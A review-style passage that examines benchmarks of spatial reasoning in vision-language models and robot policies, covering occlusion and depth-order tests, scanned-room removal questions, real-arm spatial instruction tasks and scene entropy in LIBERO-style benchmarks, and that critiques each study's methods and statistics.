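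Training worked better. In the May version, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both occlusion and perspective problems, which raised its rate of declining when objects were hidden from 41% to 63% and its accuracy on answerable occlusion questions from 50% to 70%. Training on occlusion alone did not make it decline more often when it should, and training on perspective alone lowered the rate to 8%. In the October version, the trained model never gave the misleading answer about size, but mostly because it declined to answer. It gave the true relation only 14% of the time.

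A robot that cannot tell from its current view can look from somewhere else. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to choose a view, it picked the informative one 71% of the time. In a second test, it had to decline to answer from the misleading view before choosing a better one, and its success rate fell to 23%. This matches the share of perspective questions it declined, so its main difficulty was probably noticing that it needed another view.

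Both tests concerned misleading sizes, so they don't show whether models can choose a view that reveals a hidden object. *ESI-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which small household objects lie behind furniture in a simulated room, out of sight from the starting position, so the model has to move before it can count them.

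## Saying what lies behind an object

A robot can also find out what a kettle hides by picking the kettle up. To choose the right object to pick up, a model has to predict what lifting each one would uncover, so it needs to know which objects are in front of others. Maheshwari and colleagues call this depth-ordered occlusion. They tested six VLMs on it, using 3,034 questions about pictures of indoor scenes. Trained annotators wrote the questions and correct answers, and graded all 18,204 responses.

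### Removing, seeing through and rearranging objects

The study has six tasks. The examples below use the kettle scene, which contains, from left to right, a large red mug, the kettle, a small red mug and a small blue mug. The spoon lies behind the kettle.

| Task | Questions | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 602 | If someone removes the kettle, which partly hidden objects become fully visible? | The spoon |
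| Smallest set | 330 | A milk carton also covers part of the spoon. What are the fewest objects to remove to make the spoon fully visible? | The kettle and the carton |
| Transparency | 900 | If the kettle were transparent, what would be visible through it? | The spoon |
| Reflection | 300 | Which objects have a visible reflection? | Those with reflections in the polished table |
| One swap | 602 | Which two objects should change places to give the order small red mug, kettle, large red mug, small blue mug? | The two red mugs |
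| Several swaps | 300 | Which swaps give the order kettle, large red mug, small blue mug, small red mug? | The large red mug with the kettle, then the small red mug with the blue one |

The first three tasks test depth-ordered occlusion. The swap tasks use objects in plain view for comparison and forbid swaps that would make objects collide.

The pictures come from Nano Banana 2, Google's image generator. For all tasks except reflection, the team gave it a list of 50 everyday objects per scene, arranged in chains of three to five in which each object partly hides the next. For the reflection task, it generated seven objects on a shiny surface. Annotators then erased two of the reflections in Photoshop, so the right answer was always the five objects that still had reflections.

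All six models had thinking mode on, so they could reason before answering, but each had only one try. The annotators graded by exact match, so an answer that named two of three objects was marked wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Removal | Smallest set | Transparency | Reflection | One swap | Several swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 |
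| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 22.9 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21.0 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 80.7 | 67.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 14.6 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 67.6 | 53.3 |

Scores ranged from 6% to 45% on the occlusion tasks, from 1% to 7% on reflections and from 53% to 97% on the swaps. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that VLMs can identify what a scene contains but not how its parts are arranged in depth.

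### What the agreement between tasks rules out

The main argument for this conclusion is that each model scored about the same on all three occlusion tasks. Gemini 3.1's scores differ by less than one percentage point, and only Qwen3.5-VL-397B's differ by more than nine. If the errors came from one confusing prompt, or from one step such as working out the smallest set of objects, the models should have scored higher on the other two tasks.

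The agreement doesn't rule out causes that all three tasks share, such as the same kind of crowded picture and the need to give a complete list of names. A model that independently judged each of three objects with 76% accuracy would get the whole list right 44% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 did. A model could therefore judge depth order fairly well and still score this low.

The swap tasks are easier for reasons unrelated to depth. The prompt lists the four objects to put in order, so the model doesn't have to find or name anything else. Four objects form only six pairs, so a random guess on the one-swap task has about a 17% chance of being right. The model is also told that only left-to-right positions matter.

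The team reports that fewer than 7% of responses on either swap task proposed a swap that would cause a collision, and takes this as evidence that the models perceive the objects' volumes correctly. But when one swap is enough, only one pair among the four objects produces the requested order, so a model can usually find it without considering collisions. The low collision rate would be more informative if the team had shown how often a random swap causes a collision.

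Maheshwari and colleagues also argue that larger models do little better, because accuracy on the removal task rose only from 14.9% for the smallest Qwen model to 22.9% for the largest. But accuracy on the other two occlusion tasks roughly quadrupled. The largest model also belongs to a newer generation, so size may not be the only reason for these gains.

### Reflections that should be there

The reflection scores are even harder to interpret, because the models did only about as well as random guessing among sets of five objects. The correct answer always had five of the seven objects, so picking five at random would be right one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time.

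Erasing reflections also makes the pictures physically impossible. A model that reasons correctly about optics will expect all seven objects to have reflections, and the grading counts that answer as wrong. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned that every object on a metal counter must have a reflection and listed all five objects, although only two reflections were clear. This shows that the model relied on a general rule without checking the surface, but not that it was unable to match a reflection to its object.

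### A model trained for robots

The team also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model with extra training in spatial reasoning for robots. It answered 28 of 200 questions correctly (14%), with 18% on removal, 22% on the smallest set, 14% on transparency and 2% on reflections. All 200 were questions Gemini 3.1 had failed, so this score is not comparable with those in the table.

On the full removal task, the robot model's score could be between about 10% and 54%, depending on how it would do on the questions Gemini 3.1 answered correctly. The result shows that robot training did not solve most of the hard cases, but not whether the robot model is better or worse than Gemini 3.1 overall.

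### Who knows what is behind a generated kettle

The pictures are generated, so nobody can lift the kettle to see what is behind it, and the annotators had to infer the right answers from what was visible. This is often easy, and the removal task is only about objects that are already partly visible. But the spoon becomes *fully* visible only if nothing else behind the kettle also covers it, and the annotators can't tell that from the picture. In the transparency task, the right answer would include any object completely hidden by the kettle, but nobody could know it was there.

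The annotators therefore needed clear rules. In the June 2026 version of the study, the appendix for these rules is still a placeholder that begins "This section will contain". It briefly defines full visibility and partial occlusion but doesn't give the rules for individual tasks. A second reviewer checked every question, answer and grade, but the team reports no human scores, so it is unclear how many of the models' errors are on questions where careful people would also disagree.

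Another problem is that the prompt for the smallest-set task asks for a set, but the grading rules require the objects in the right order. If graders applied the order rule strictly, a model that named the right two objects in random order would lose half its marks.

The small size of some objects may also have made the task harder. The pictures are 720 by 480 pixels, and the instructions to the image generator set the height of the most distant objects at 5% of the picture's height, or 24 pixels. Each of Qwen3-VL-8B's visual tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an object at the back could be smaller than the area one token covers.

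In response to doubts about generated images, Maheshwari and colleagues say that the same models handle the swaps well on similar pictures. This is good evidence that the models could recognize the named objects. But an image generator may draw whole objects well and still make mistakes where objects overlap, which would affect only the occlusion tasks. The team plans to repeat some of the tests with real photographs.

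### Attention to the area behind an object

To look for the cause of the errors, the team examined 163 wrong answers by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the occlusion tasks. It first measured where the model's attention went when it began its answer. A segmentation model outlined the object named in the question, and a depth-estimation model found the nearby areas at the right depth. For the removal question about the kettle, these would be the areas around the kettle that lie farther from the camera. The measure is the share of visual attention that falls there:

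$$\text{DGAR} = \frac{A_D}{A_T + A_D + A_I}$$

*A_D* is the attention to areas at the right depth, *A_T* is the attention to the named object, and *A_I* is the attention to the rest of the picture. The abbreviation stands for depth-guided attention relevance.

The areas at the right depth received well under 5% of the attention, and the rest of the picture about 80%. The team compares this with a chance level of one third, which would be correct only if the three regions were equally large. The study's own formula defines chance as the region's share of the visual tokens, so a relevant area covering 4% of the picture would receive 4% of the attention by chance.

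The team also classified every failure by the region that received the most attention, and all 163 were labelled "Attention Dispersed". This is almost inevitable when one of the regions covers nearly the whole picture. Comparing the failures with the model's correct answers would be more informative, but the team shows correct answers only as individual examples. Attention measured at the start of the answer may also miss the moment when a reasoning model examined the area.

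### Restoring the image stage by stage

The second experiment copied internal vectors from one run into another, as Song and colleagues did for left and right, a method called activation patching. The team first replaced the patches showing the named object, or those at the right depth, with random noise. It then restored the original vectors at one point in the network at a time and measured how far the model's original prediction recovered:

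$$S = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noise}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noise}}}$$

Each *p* is the probability of the token that the model originally ranked first. If noise lowers this probability from 80% to 30% and the restored vectors raise it to 40%, the recovery score is 0.2.

When Maheshwari and colleagues restored layers of the vision encoder, recovery was close to 1. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the mergers, which join groups of patches into visual tokens, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. They conclude that depth information becomes inaccessible at the merging step.

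The results don't support this well. The language model receives the picture only through the mergers. The vectors that restored the prediction at its first layer came from an ordinary run, so their information about the picture had already passed through the mergers. Full recovery at that layer is evidence that the information survived the mergers.

The low scores at the mergers may have a simpler explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B has four mergers, one for the encoder's final output and three for features from earlier layers. The team restored one at a time, which left noise in the others. This may explain only part of the result, because restoring a late encoder layer also leaves noise in two of the four mergers, and recovery there was almost complete.

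Another limitation is that all 163 cases were failures, so the experiment measured how the probability of a token from an incorrect response recovered. At best, this shows which parts of the network support a wrong answer, but it can't show where the model lost the information needed for the right one.

Noise on the named object disrupted the model's predictions more than noise on the areas behind it. This fits the idea that the model bases its answers largely on the object named in the question, but obscuring that object would make any question about it harder to answer.

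### Depth order after the merger

A simpler test shows that the same model can pass depth order through its mergers. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested VLMs on pictures of two overlapping shapes. Neither size nor height in the picture revealed which shape was in front, so a model had to detect which outline interrupted the other. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 88.7% of these questions correctly in a single pass, compared with 50% for guessing, so the language model must have received the depth order in most cases. The BedBench probe also recovered colour counts from visual tokens after the merger in a larger Qwen model. The mergers could still lose information in crowded scenes with small objects that they preserve for two large shapes.

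Zhang then studied three small models as they wrote out their reasoning. A probe on a middle layer of the language model recovered the true depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy, even among cases where the model had written the same claim. A model could therefore write that a hexagon was on top while its vectors encoded the opposite order. Shifting the vectors in the direction the probe had found didn't improve accuracy, so the models may not use the information in this form.

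On three sets of overlapping shapes, written reasoning changed 3,014 of seven small models' answers from right to wrong and 2,502 from wrong to right. In 57% of the new errors, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. In another 24%, that relation was true, but the model still chose the wrong option.

Once a model has written down a relation, it hardly uses the picture. Zhang swapped each picture for one with the opposite depth order and had models answer either directly or after reading their own reasoning about the first picture, with the conclusion removed. The swap made Qwen3-VL-8B 62 percentage points less likely to give the answer that was right for the first picture when it answered directly, but only 8 points less likely when it read its reasoning. With pictures made by pasting photographed objects over one another, the average effect similarly fell from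 20.5 points to 3.0.

Stronger models can avoid this. When the new picture contradicted their own reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture. Three other recent models, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, mostly followed the text, but Zhang ran these with reasoning off. Claude and GPT-6 Astra reasoned again before they answered, so the difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than better vision.

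All six models in Maheshwari and colleagues' study reasoned before answering, so false statements in that written reasoning could explain some of their errors. Such statements probably explain few of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's errors, because its accuracy on a broader set of spatial questions was only 1.4 percentage points lower after reasoning (91.4%) than when it answered directly (92.8%).

### Removing objects from scanned rooms

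Three-dimensional scans of real rooms combine views from many positions, so what an object hides in one view is known from another. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses scans of 182 rooms as the basis for 3,862 questions of 16 types. Some are about the room as it is, and others are about what would change if someone moved or removed an object or rotated the whole layout. The models see only ordinary photographs taken before the change.

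A program works out whether an object is hidden by tracing lines from the camera to points on the object's surface and checking whether anything blocks them. For a question about removing another object, it deletes that object from the scan and traces the lines again. Scans can have gaps, so at least two people also checked each question. They and a third reviewer corrected 157 of the program's answers.

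The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 58.0% over the 16 types, compared with 87.2% for twelve volunteers and 25.9% for random answers. It scored about 67% on questions about the unchanged room and 45% when a single object moved or disappeared. It scored 69% when the whole room rotated, so questions that require imagining a change are not always harder. Six models specially trained in spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to the score for random answers.

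Removal questions ask whether a target would be unobstructed, partly hidden or not visible once another object is removed. In one example, the models were asked how much of a bottle of hand soap would be visible without the tap in front of it. They answered that it would be fully visible, although other objects would still cover part of it. According to Li and colleagues, the models mistakenly treat the removed object as the only thing in the way and assume that an object they can see at all must be unobstructed.

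Either mistake would also lower the scores in Maheshwari and colleagues' study. A model would list too many objects in the removal task and stop after naming one in the smallest-set task. Li and colleagues give examples of the mistakes but don't report how often they occur.

Training can greatly improve answers to removal questions. The team trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,249 questions about other rooms, using either correct answers or reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's accuracy on three kinds of question about hidden objects, each with three answer options.

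| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Unchanged room | After removing an object | After moving an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6 | 32.9 | 51.8 |
| Trained on correct answers | 80.5 | 83.3 | 54.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.3 | 62.0 | 46.8 |

Before training, the model did no better than guessing on removal questions. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled its score without changing the vision encoder or the merger, so the visual tokens may already have contained much of the information it needed. The model could also have learned which of the three answers is usually right. The small changes in the last column suggest that neither form of training taught it a general way to work out which objects hide others.

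Strong models seem to have more trouble recovering a room's layout than imagining a change to it. Adding a written description of the room's three-dimensional layout raised the scores of two proprietary models by an average of 30.7 points across all question types. Two general open-weight models gained 10.9 points, and two models with special spatial training lost 3.3. Asking for written reasoning had no consistent effect.

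Ordinary photographs produce similar results. For *MindEdit-Bench*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) photographed 120 rooms with smartphones and asked models which movement of an object would make the object appear in or disappear from another photograph. The best of 15 models answered 40.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 87.0% for the majority answer of three people. Weaker models often chose "none of the above". Qwen3-VL-8B did so 73% of the time, although that was the correct answer to only 14% of the questions.

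A related task in the same study suggests that models find depth particularly difficult. They had to say where one object would be relative to another after a move. They were right 18.0% of the time when the correct direction was directly left or right, but only 7.4% of the time when it was directly towards or away from the camera. So the low scores on hidden objects don't come only from using generated pictures, although these tests also require models to combine several views.

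In all these tests, the object the models have to reason about appears in at least one picture. In *SceneFunRI*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 855 questions in which models must mark where an object hidden from view is likely to be, given a task and common knowledge about rooms. The team tried firmer instructions, written reasoning and ruling out areas one by one, and found that the models' ability remained unstable.

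## Following spatial instructions with a real robot arm

A pointing test only requires a model to mark the right object, but a VLA has to turn an instruction into movement, so it can fail by moving the arm badly as well as by misunderstanding the instruction. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) uses a test on a real robot arm designed to tell these failures apart.

### Six tasks at one table

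All six tasks use the same low-cost SO-101 arm, the same table and the same bowl.

| Task | Example instruction |
|---|---|
| Object state | Place the closed white cup in the bowl. |
| Relative size | Place the smallest object in the bowl. |
| Referential description | Place the pencil sharpener furthest from the yellow pen in the bowl. |
| Relational placement | Place the green pen to the left of the red block. |
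| Ordinal position | Place the third object from the left in the bowl. |
| Counting | Leave exactly two objects in the bowl. |

People steered the arm through 1,200 demonstrations, 200 for each task. The team trained five policies (trained controllers) on these demonstrations and then ran 2,892 tests. Each test was pass or fail, usually with a 60-second time limit. No scene had more than five objects to choose from.

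Phrases like "left" and "third from the left" describe positions from the robot's viewpoint. The policies receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera that faces the robot, so left and right should appear reversed in the fixed camera's images. A policy can learn to use the robot's viewpoint from the demonstrations, but this conflicts with VLMs' tendency to use the camera's viewpoint.

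Three policies completed all 900 runs: π0.5, MolmoAct2, and a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 whose language model stayed unchanged during training. Another version of GR00T N1.7, with every part retrained, succeeded in only 25 of 120 runs on the kinds of instruction it had trained on. VLA-0, which writes its movements as numbers in text, failed all 72 of its runs. The team did not test these two further, because it could have learned little from their failures on new instructions when they had not learned the ones they trained on.

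### The upside-down white cup

A robot can fail on a new instruction because the object, the word or the movement is unfamiliar. Spa-Bench makes these causes less likely by withholding only certain pairings from training. For example, no training instruction mentions an upside-down white cup, but some mention other upside-down objects, such as a striped cup. The policies also see the arm pick up an upside-down white cup during training, with the instruction "Move a white cup into the bowl".

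In the test, two white cups stand on the table, one upright and one upside down, and the robot has to take the upside-down one. The object, the concept and the movement are each familiar, and only their combination in a spatial instruction is new.

The other tasks also have withheld pairings. In relational placement, for example, the policies learn "left", "right", "front" and "behind" with several pairs of objects, but never with the green pen and the red block. The table shows the percentage of successful runs. The last two columns cover the same 120 scenes, first with the spatial instruction and then with one that names the target directly.

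| Policy | Familiar pairings | Withheld pairings | Withheld, matched scenes | Target named, matched scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 89.2 |
| π0.5 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 67.5 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 81.7 |

All three policies did much worse on withheld pairings, although none failed completely. They could often combine a familiar word with a familiar object for the first time, but not reliably.

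### Naming the target directly

The last column gives the results for direct instructions, which control for problems with movement or grip. In one scene, the spatial instruction identifies the target as the crushed can closest to a toy aeroplane, and the direct one is "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl". Both require the same movement with the same can in the same position. If the robot succeeds with the direct instruction but takes the wrong can with the spatial one, a weak grip can't be the reason. Naming the target raised success by 28 to 40 percentage points, so many of the failures came from the spatial description.

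The control doesn't show that spatial language alone accounts for the whole difference, because the policies had seen the direct instructions in training but not the withheld pairings. Familiar spatial instructions are a fairer comparison. Averaged over the three policies, success was 85% when the instruction named the target, 70% with familiar spatial instructions and 49% with withheld pairings in the matched scenes. More than half of the 36-point gap between direct instructions and withheld pairings may therefore come from the new pairing, and the rest from spatial language in general. This division is rough because the familiar instructions used different scenes.

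Some direct instructions may also have been easier to satisfy. "Move a white cup into the bowl" doesn't specify which white cup, and the direct training instruction for the green pen was to place it "next to" the red block, without specifying a side. If the controls used the same wording, they removed part of the task as well as the spatial description. Tien-Smith and colleagues note that changing an instruction can alter the robot's attention and path as well as its choice of target.

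### Different failures in different tasks

The overall scores hide large differences between the tasks. This table shows the percentage of successful runs for the three policies combined.

| Task | Familiar pairings | Withheld pairings | Target named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 58 | 0 | 65 |
| Ordinal position | 43 | 47 | 93 |
| Object state | 85 | 49 | 95 |
| Referential description | 72 | 53 | 70 |
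| Relative size | 88 | 59 | 98 |
| Relational placement | 72 | 67 | 87 |

Counting accounts for about 40% of the overall drop between familiar and withheld pairings. All 150 withheld counting runs failed, and in 148 of them the robot took no action. In both withheld cases, the bowl started with two objects, and the robot had to remove one to leave one or add one to leave three. If each counting demonstration moved a single object, the demonstrations started with zero, one, three or four objects in the bowl, and many ended with two. The policies may have learned that two objects in the bowl mean the job is done. That would be a failure to count, but a much narrower one than one might infer from the 0% success rate.

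In 75 of the 77 failures on the object-state task, the robot chose the wrong object from the right category, such as the upright white cup. Picking one of the two cups at random would be right half the time, but GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 were right in only 34% and 36% of runs. MolmoAct2 was right in 76%. The two below-chance scores suggest that something in training led those policies away from the correct cup. No training instruction about a cup's state had made the upside-down white cup the right choice, so they may have learned to prefer the other one.

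For ordinal position, by contrast, withholding pairings from training made no clear difference. The policies were right less than half the time even on familiar pairings. In 74 of the 79 failures on withheld pairings, they chose the wrong object. Success rose to 93% when the instruction named the object, so the arm could reach it.

The evidence for misunderstanding is weaker for referential descriptions. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 54% of the withheld runs and 60% of the runs with a named target, which suggests that it often had trouble handling these objects. In 32 of their 39 failures on relational placement, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 went to the right object and then got the relation wrong.

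### Rewording and standing still

Tien-Smith and colleagues reworded the spatial and direct instructions for 60 of the matched scenes. Success with spatial instructions fell by 7 to 15 points. With direct instructions, the success rates of π0.5 and MolmoAct2 didn't change, while GR00T N1.7's fell from 82% to 70%. The advantage of naming the target therefore doesn't depend on one phrasing, and spatial descriptions seem more sensitive to wording.

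Success rates were also lower with familiar objects borrowed from other tasks. Across five tasks, success on familiar spatial concepts was 64% to 70% with the usual objects and 53% to 55% with borrowed ones, though the comparison is loose because the scenes also differed in other ways. More encouragingly, no policy defaulted to putting a juggling ball in the bowl when the instruction asked for it beside another object, even though every demonstration with the ball had put it in the bowl.

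In some scenes, the robot should have stayed still because no object matched the instruction. For example, the instruction might ask for the fourth object in a row of three, or for a cup in a state that no cup on the table was in. The robot moved in all 60 runs of each of these two kinds. When no object fitted a referential description, it stayed still in 3 of 60 runs. The demonstrations had not taught the policies to refuse, so these results show what the policies do by default, not what they could learn.

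The policies did better when the requested condition already held. They correctly stayed still in 80% to 85% of runs when the bowl contained the right number of objects, and in 75% to 95% when an object was already in the right place. The placement scores are misleading because the policies apparently tended to stand still whenever the two objects were close together. When the object was nearby but on the wrong side, and the robot needed to move it, success was only 5% to 15%. The counting scores are misleading too, because the robot also stood still in nearly all the withheld counting runs.

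### Scenes that give the task away

Many robot benchmarks would miss these errors, because a robot can succeed without using the instruction if each scene comes with only one task. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, call this low scene entropy. Scene entropy, *H*, measures how uncertain the task remains once the starting scene is known. It is the average of the entropies *h* of the individual scenes:

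$$H = \sum_{s} w_s h_s, \qquad h_s = \sum_{t} q_{st} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{st}}$$

Here *w_s* is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene *s*, and *q_st* is the share of those that show task *t*. The entropy is zero bits for a scene with one task and four bits for a scene with 16 equally common tasks.

By this measure, LIBERO, which many VLA studies use for testing, averages only 0.880 bits over its four main sets of tasks. Almost all of this comes from the Goal set, in which ten tasks share one scene. If the idea is right, a robot should need the instruction much more in that set than in the others. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the instructions with unrelated random sentences, so their results can be used to check this. The table lists their success rates for π0.5 alongside Guo and colleagues' entropy figures.

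| LIBERO set | Scene entropy (bits) | Original instruction | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 98.8 | 66.4 |
| Object | 0 | 98.2 | 64.9 |
| Goal | 3.32 | 98.0 | 11.7 |
| Long | 0.20 | 92.4 | 78.6 |

With a random sentence as the instruction, π0.5 still completed about two thirds of the Spatial and Object tasks. A 98% success rate on these sets is therefore weak evidence that the robot understood the instruction. The random sentences lowered success everywhere, however, so the policy made at least some use of language. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) likewise found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly on LIBERO when the instruction was empty or its direction words were changed, but little when it was rephrased or named an absent object.

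In six real scenes, Jiang and colleagues asked robot policies to pick up a different object from the one they had learned to pick up there. The new target was visible and within reach. π0.5 went for the object it had learned to pick up in 80.8% of runs and the named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Probes could still recover the named object from the policies' internal vectors with high accuracy. As with the small VLMs that miscounted shapes, the information was present but seldom determined the response.

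Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported an earlier sign of this problem in *LIBERO-PRO*. They pointed out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. Policies that scored over 90% on the standard test nearly always failed when objects moved or the task changed. In one demonstration, a robot instructed to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, and it grasped at empty air when the bottle was gone.

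But some of the benchmark's scores were wrong. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released code gave the policy the original instruction even when it scored the robot on a changed task, so a policy that obeyed perfectly would have failed. The error affected the tests with changed tasks or reworded instructions, but not those with moved objects.

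Success rates fall less in the corrected results, but the drop is still large. π0.5 succeeded in 92% to 99% of runs on the original tasks, 11% to 53% on changed tasks, and 9% to 47% after objects swapped places. GR00T N1.7 almost never succeeded after a swap.

Chen and Hou's team also looked at what π0.5 did when it failed. People labelled 381 runs in which the instruction or scene had changed. In 52%, the robot repeated what it had learned for the original task, and in another 15% it carried out a different task from its training. It moved without any clear pattern in only 4%. In nine of these runs, the team also put another object where the target usually stood and then shifted it by 10 centimetres. The robot followed the object to its new position every time, although the instruction named something else. It was therefore using its camera to guide its hand, but not to decide which object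 the instruction meant.

### Making the instruction necessary

RoboFollow is built so that the scene doesn't reveal the task. Its 75 training tasks share six starting scenes in simulation, which gives an entropy of 3.78 bits. They cover spatial relations, object attributes, restrictions on the path of the arm, and simple logic such as "if" and "not". Guo and colleagues tested nine policies at four levels. For one instruction, to pick up the block to the right of the red ball, the levels work like this:

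- At L0, the scene and the instruction are the same as in training.
- At L1, the red and green balls swap places, so a different block is now to the right of the red ball.
- At L2, the scene is the same as in training, but the instruction describes the block in a new way, as the one to the left of the red cylinder.
- At L3, both the scene and the instruction change.

Every movement the robot needs has appeared in training. The team scores intent separately from execution, so a policy earns intent points for going to the right object or place and execution points for completing the movement. The table shows average intent scores over the four task families for five of the policies. Motus is a world-action model, which learns to predict future video as well as movements.

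| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92 | 56 | 39 | 36 |
| ACoT-VLA | 93 | 47 | 39 | 36 |
| π0 | 94 | 43 | 27 | 30 |
| Motus | 68 | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

π0.5's execution scores were only two or three points below its intent scores, so it could usually complete the task once it had chosen the right object or place. The drop after L0 therefore comes mostly from wrong choices.

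In the spatial family, six of the nine policies had an intent score of zero at L1, including π0, which had scored 98.2 at L0. Random choices would sometimes have been right, so a score of zero suggests that the policies went back to where the correct block had been in training.

The training makes this shortcut possible because each spatial instruction always came with the same layout, apart from shifts of a centimetre or two. "Right of the red ball" therefore always meant the same spot on the table. High scene entropy forces a policy to use the instruction, and π0.5's average intent score over all levels fell from 56 to 12 when the instruction was empty. But the policy can use the words as a label for a memorized movement without working out what they mean. The results show that this kind of training doesn't teach spatial language, but they don't show that VLAs can't learn it.

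### Better vision-language models and other attempted fixes

The VLM inside the robot policy may not understand the scene. Guo and colleagues asked VLMs 20 simple questions about the positions and colours of objects in one scene. The VLM inside π0.5 answered two correctly before the team trained π0.5 on the benchmark's tasks, and three afterwards. PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0.5 was built, answered only one correctly, so robot training did not cause the low score. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 correctly.

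A policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B and trained on the same family of tasks had an intent score of 68 at L0 and 6 at L1. A π0.5 trained on the same data scored 94 and 76, even though its VLM is much worse. Evidently, a VLM's ability to answer a question about the scene correctly doesn't ensure that the robot will act on the answer.

Other remedies helped little or lowered scores. Training the Qwen policy on picture questions alongside the robot tasks didn't improve its L1 scores. A method that amplifies the instruction's influence on π0.5's movements cut the model's L0 score from 94 to 56. Training with five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 42 to 53 but left L2 at about 32.

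Guo and colleagues also ran a small test of π0.5 on a real robot. It succeeded in 20 of 40 runs with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so difficulty could explain some of the gap, although the new set had fewer of the harder stacking tasks. Four of the six successes came from a single instruction, to pick up the blue cube. When told to pick up the red cube, the robot failed all five times, and in one of those runs it tried to pick up the blue one.

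### Choosing the wrong object or fumbling the right one

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSPA*, watched failed runs to see how often choosing the wrong object caused the failure. Their simulated benchmark has 56 basic tasks, each at five levels of difficulty. In the spatial tasks, higher levels have more objects to choose from. The instructions depend on size, distance, row and column, relations between objects, or another person's viewpoint.

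The two best of the four VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, succeeded in only 42% and 39% of the spatial runs at the easiest level, and in 24% and 21% at the hardest. For both policies, the team examined up to 20 failures for each of the hardest tasks. In over 70% of the spatial failures, the robot went for the wrong object. In most of the rest, it chose the right one but failed to grasp or lift it.

This split depends on the level, because more distractors give a robot more chances to choose wrongly. It also doesn't show whether the robot would have lifted the right object in the runs where it went to the wrong one. But in easier versions of the tasks, where colour alone identified the target among the same kinds and numbers of objects, success stayed between 71% and 81% at all five levels. So, as in Spa-Bench, the robot could usually handle the objects when the description was simple.

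In another easy version, the instructions identified objects by row and column but always counted from left to right and from far to near, and success was 84% to 87%. In the full task, where the direction of counting varies, π0.5 scored 24% and X-VLA 9% at the hardest level. A fixed direction makes it easier for a model to learn that a phrase means a certain place, which is the same shortcut that RoboFollow exposes at L1.

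Fan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of luck from their scores. If *SR* is the success rate and a scene contains *n* objects, the corrected score is

$$100 \times \frac{SR - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

A policy that picked objects at random and lifted every one of them would score zero. On average, π0.5 scored −4 at the easiest level and 8 at the hardest, and X-VLA scored 3 and 11. Both scores rose even though the success rates fell by almost half. The policies succeeded more often at the easiest level because a random pick is more likely to be right when there are fewer objects, so the fall in success doesn't show that they got worse at choosing.

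The corrected score still depends on both choosing the right object and handling it successfully, because *SR* counts only completed runs. Suppose a robot chooses correctly between two objects 75% of the time but drops 40% of what it picks up. Its success rate is 45% and its corrected score is −10, which looks worse than guessing. The team attributes the negative scores of the two weakest policies to a lack of spatial reasoning, but poor grasping could also produce them.

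### Training with the same instruction in different scenes

If a policy memorizes a movement for each instruction, demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements should help. RoboFollow didn't test this, but Chen and Hou's team did, on a real UR5e, a larger arm common in industry. They trained one copy of π0.5 on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, in which the same instruction required reaching to different places.

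When objects were in positions neither copy had seen, the first copy succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the second in 30. A third copy, which also processed matching demonstrations from different layouts in the same training step, succeeded in 35. On the original layout, success fell only from 40 of 40 runs to 37. All three copies had the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from the variety of the demonstrations.

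The gains were smaller in simulation. On the corrected LIBERO-PRO, average success rose from 36% to 59% after objects swapped places, and from 21% to 28% on changed tasks. The new layouts also have to look different to the camera. When the team mirrored scenes front to back, the main objects stayed in similar parts of the picture although the correct movement had changed, and success on the original tasks in that set fell from 94% to 24%.

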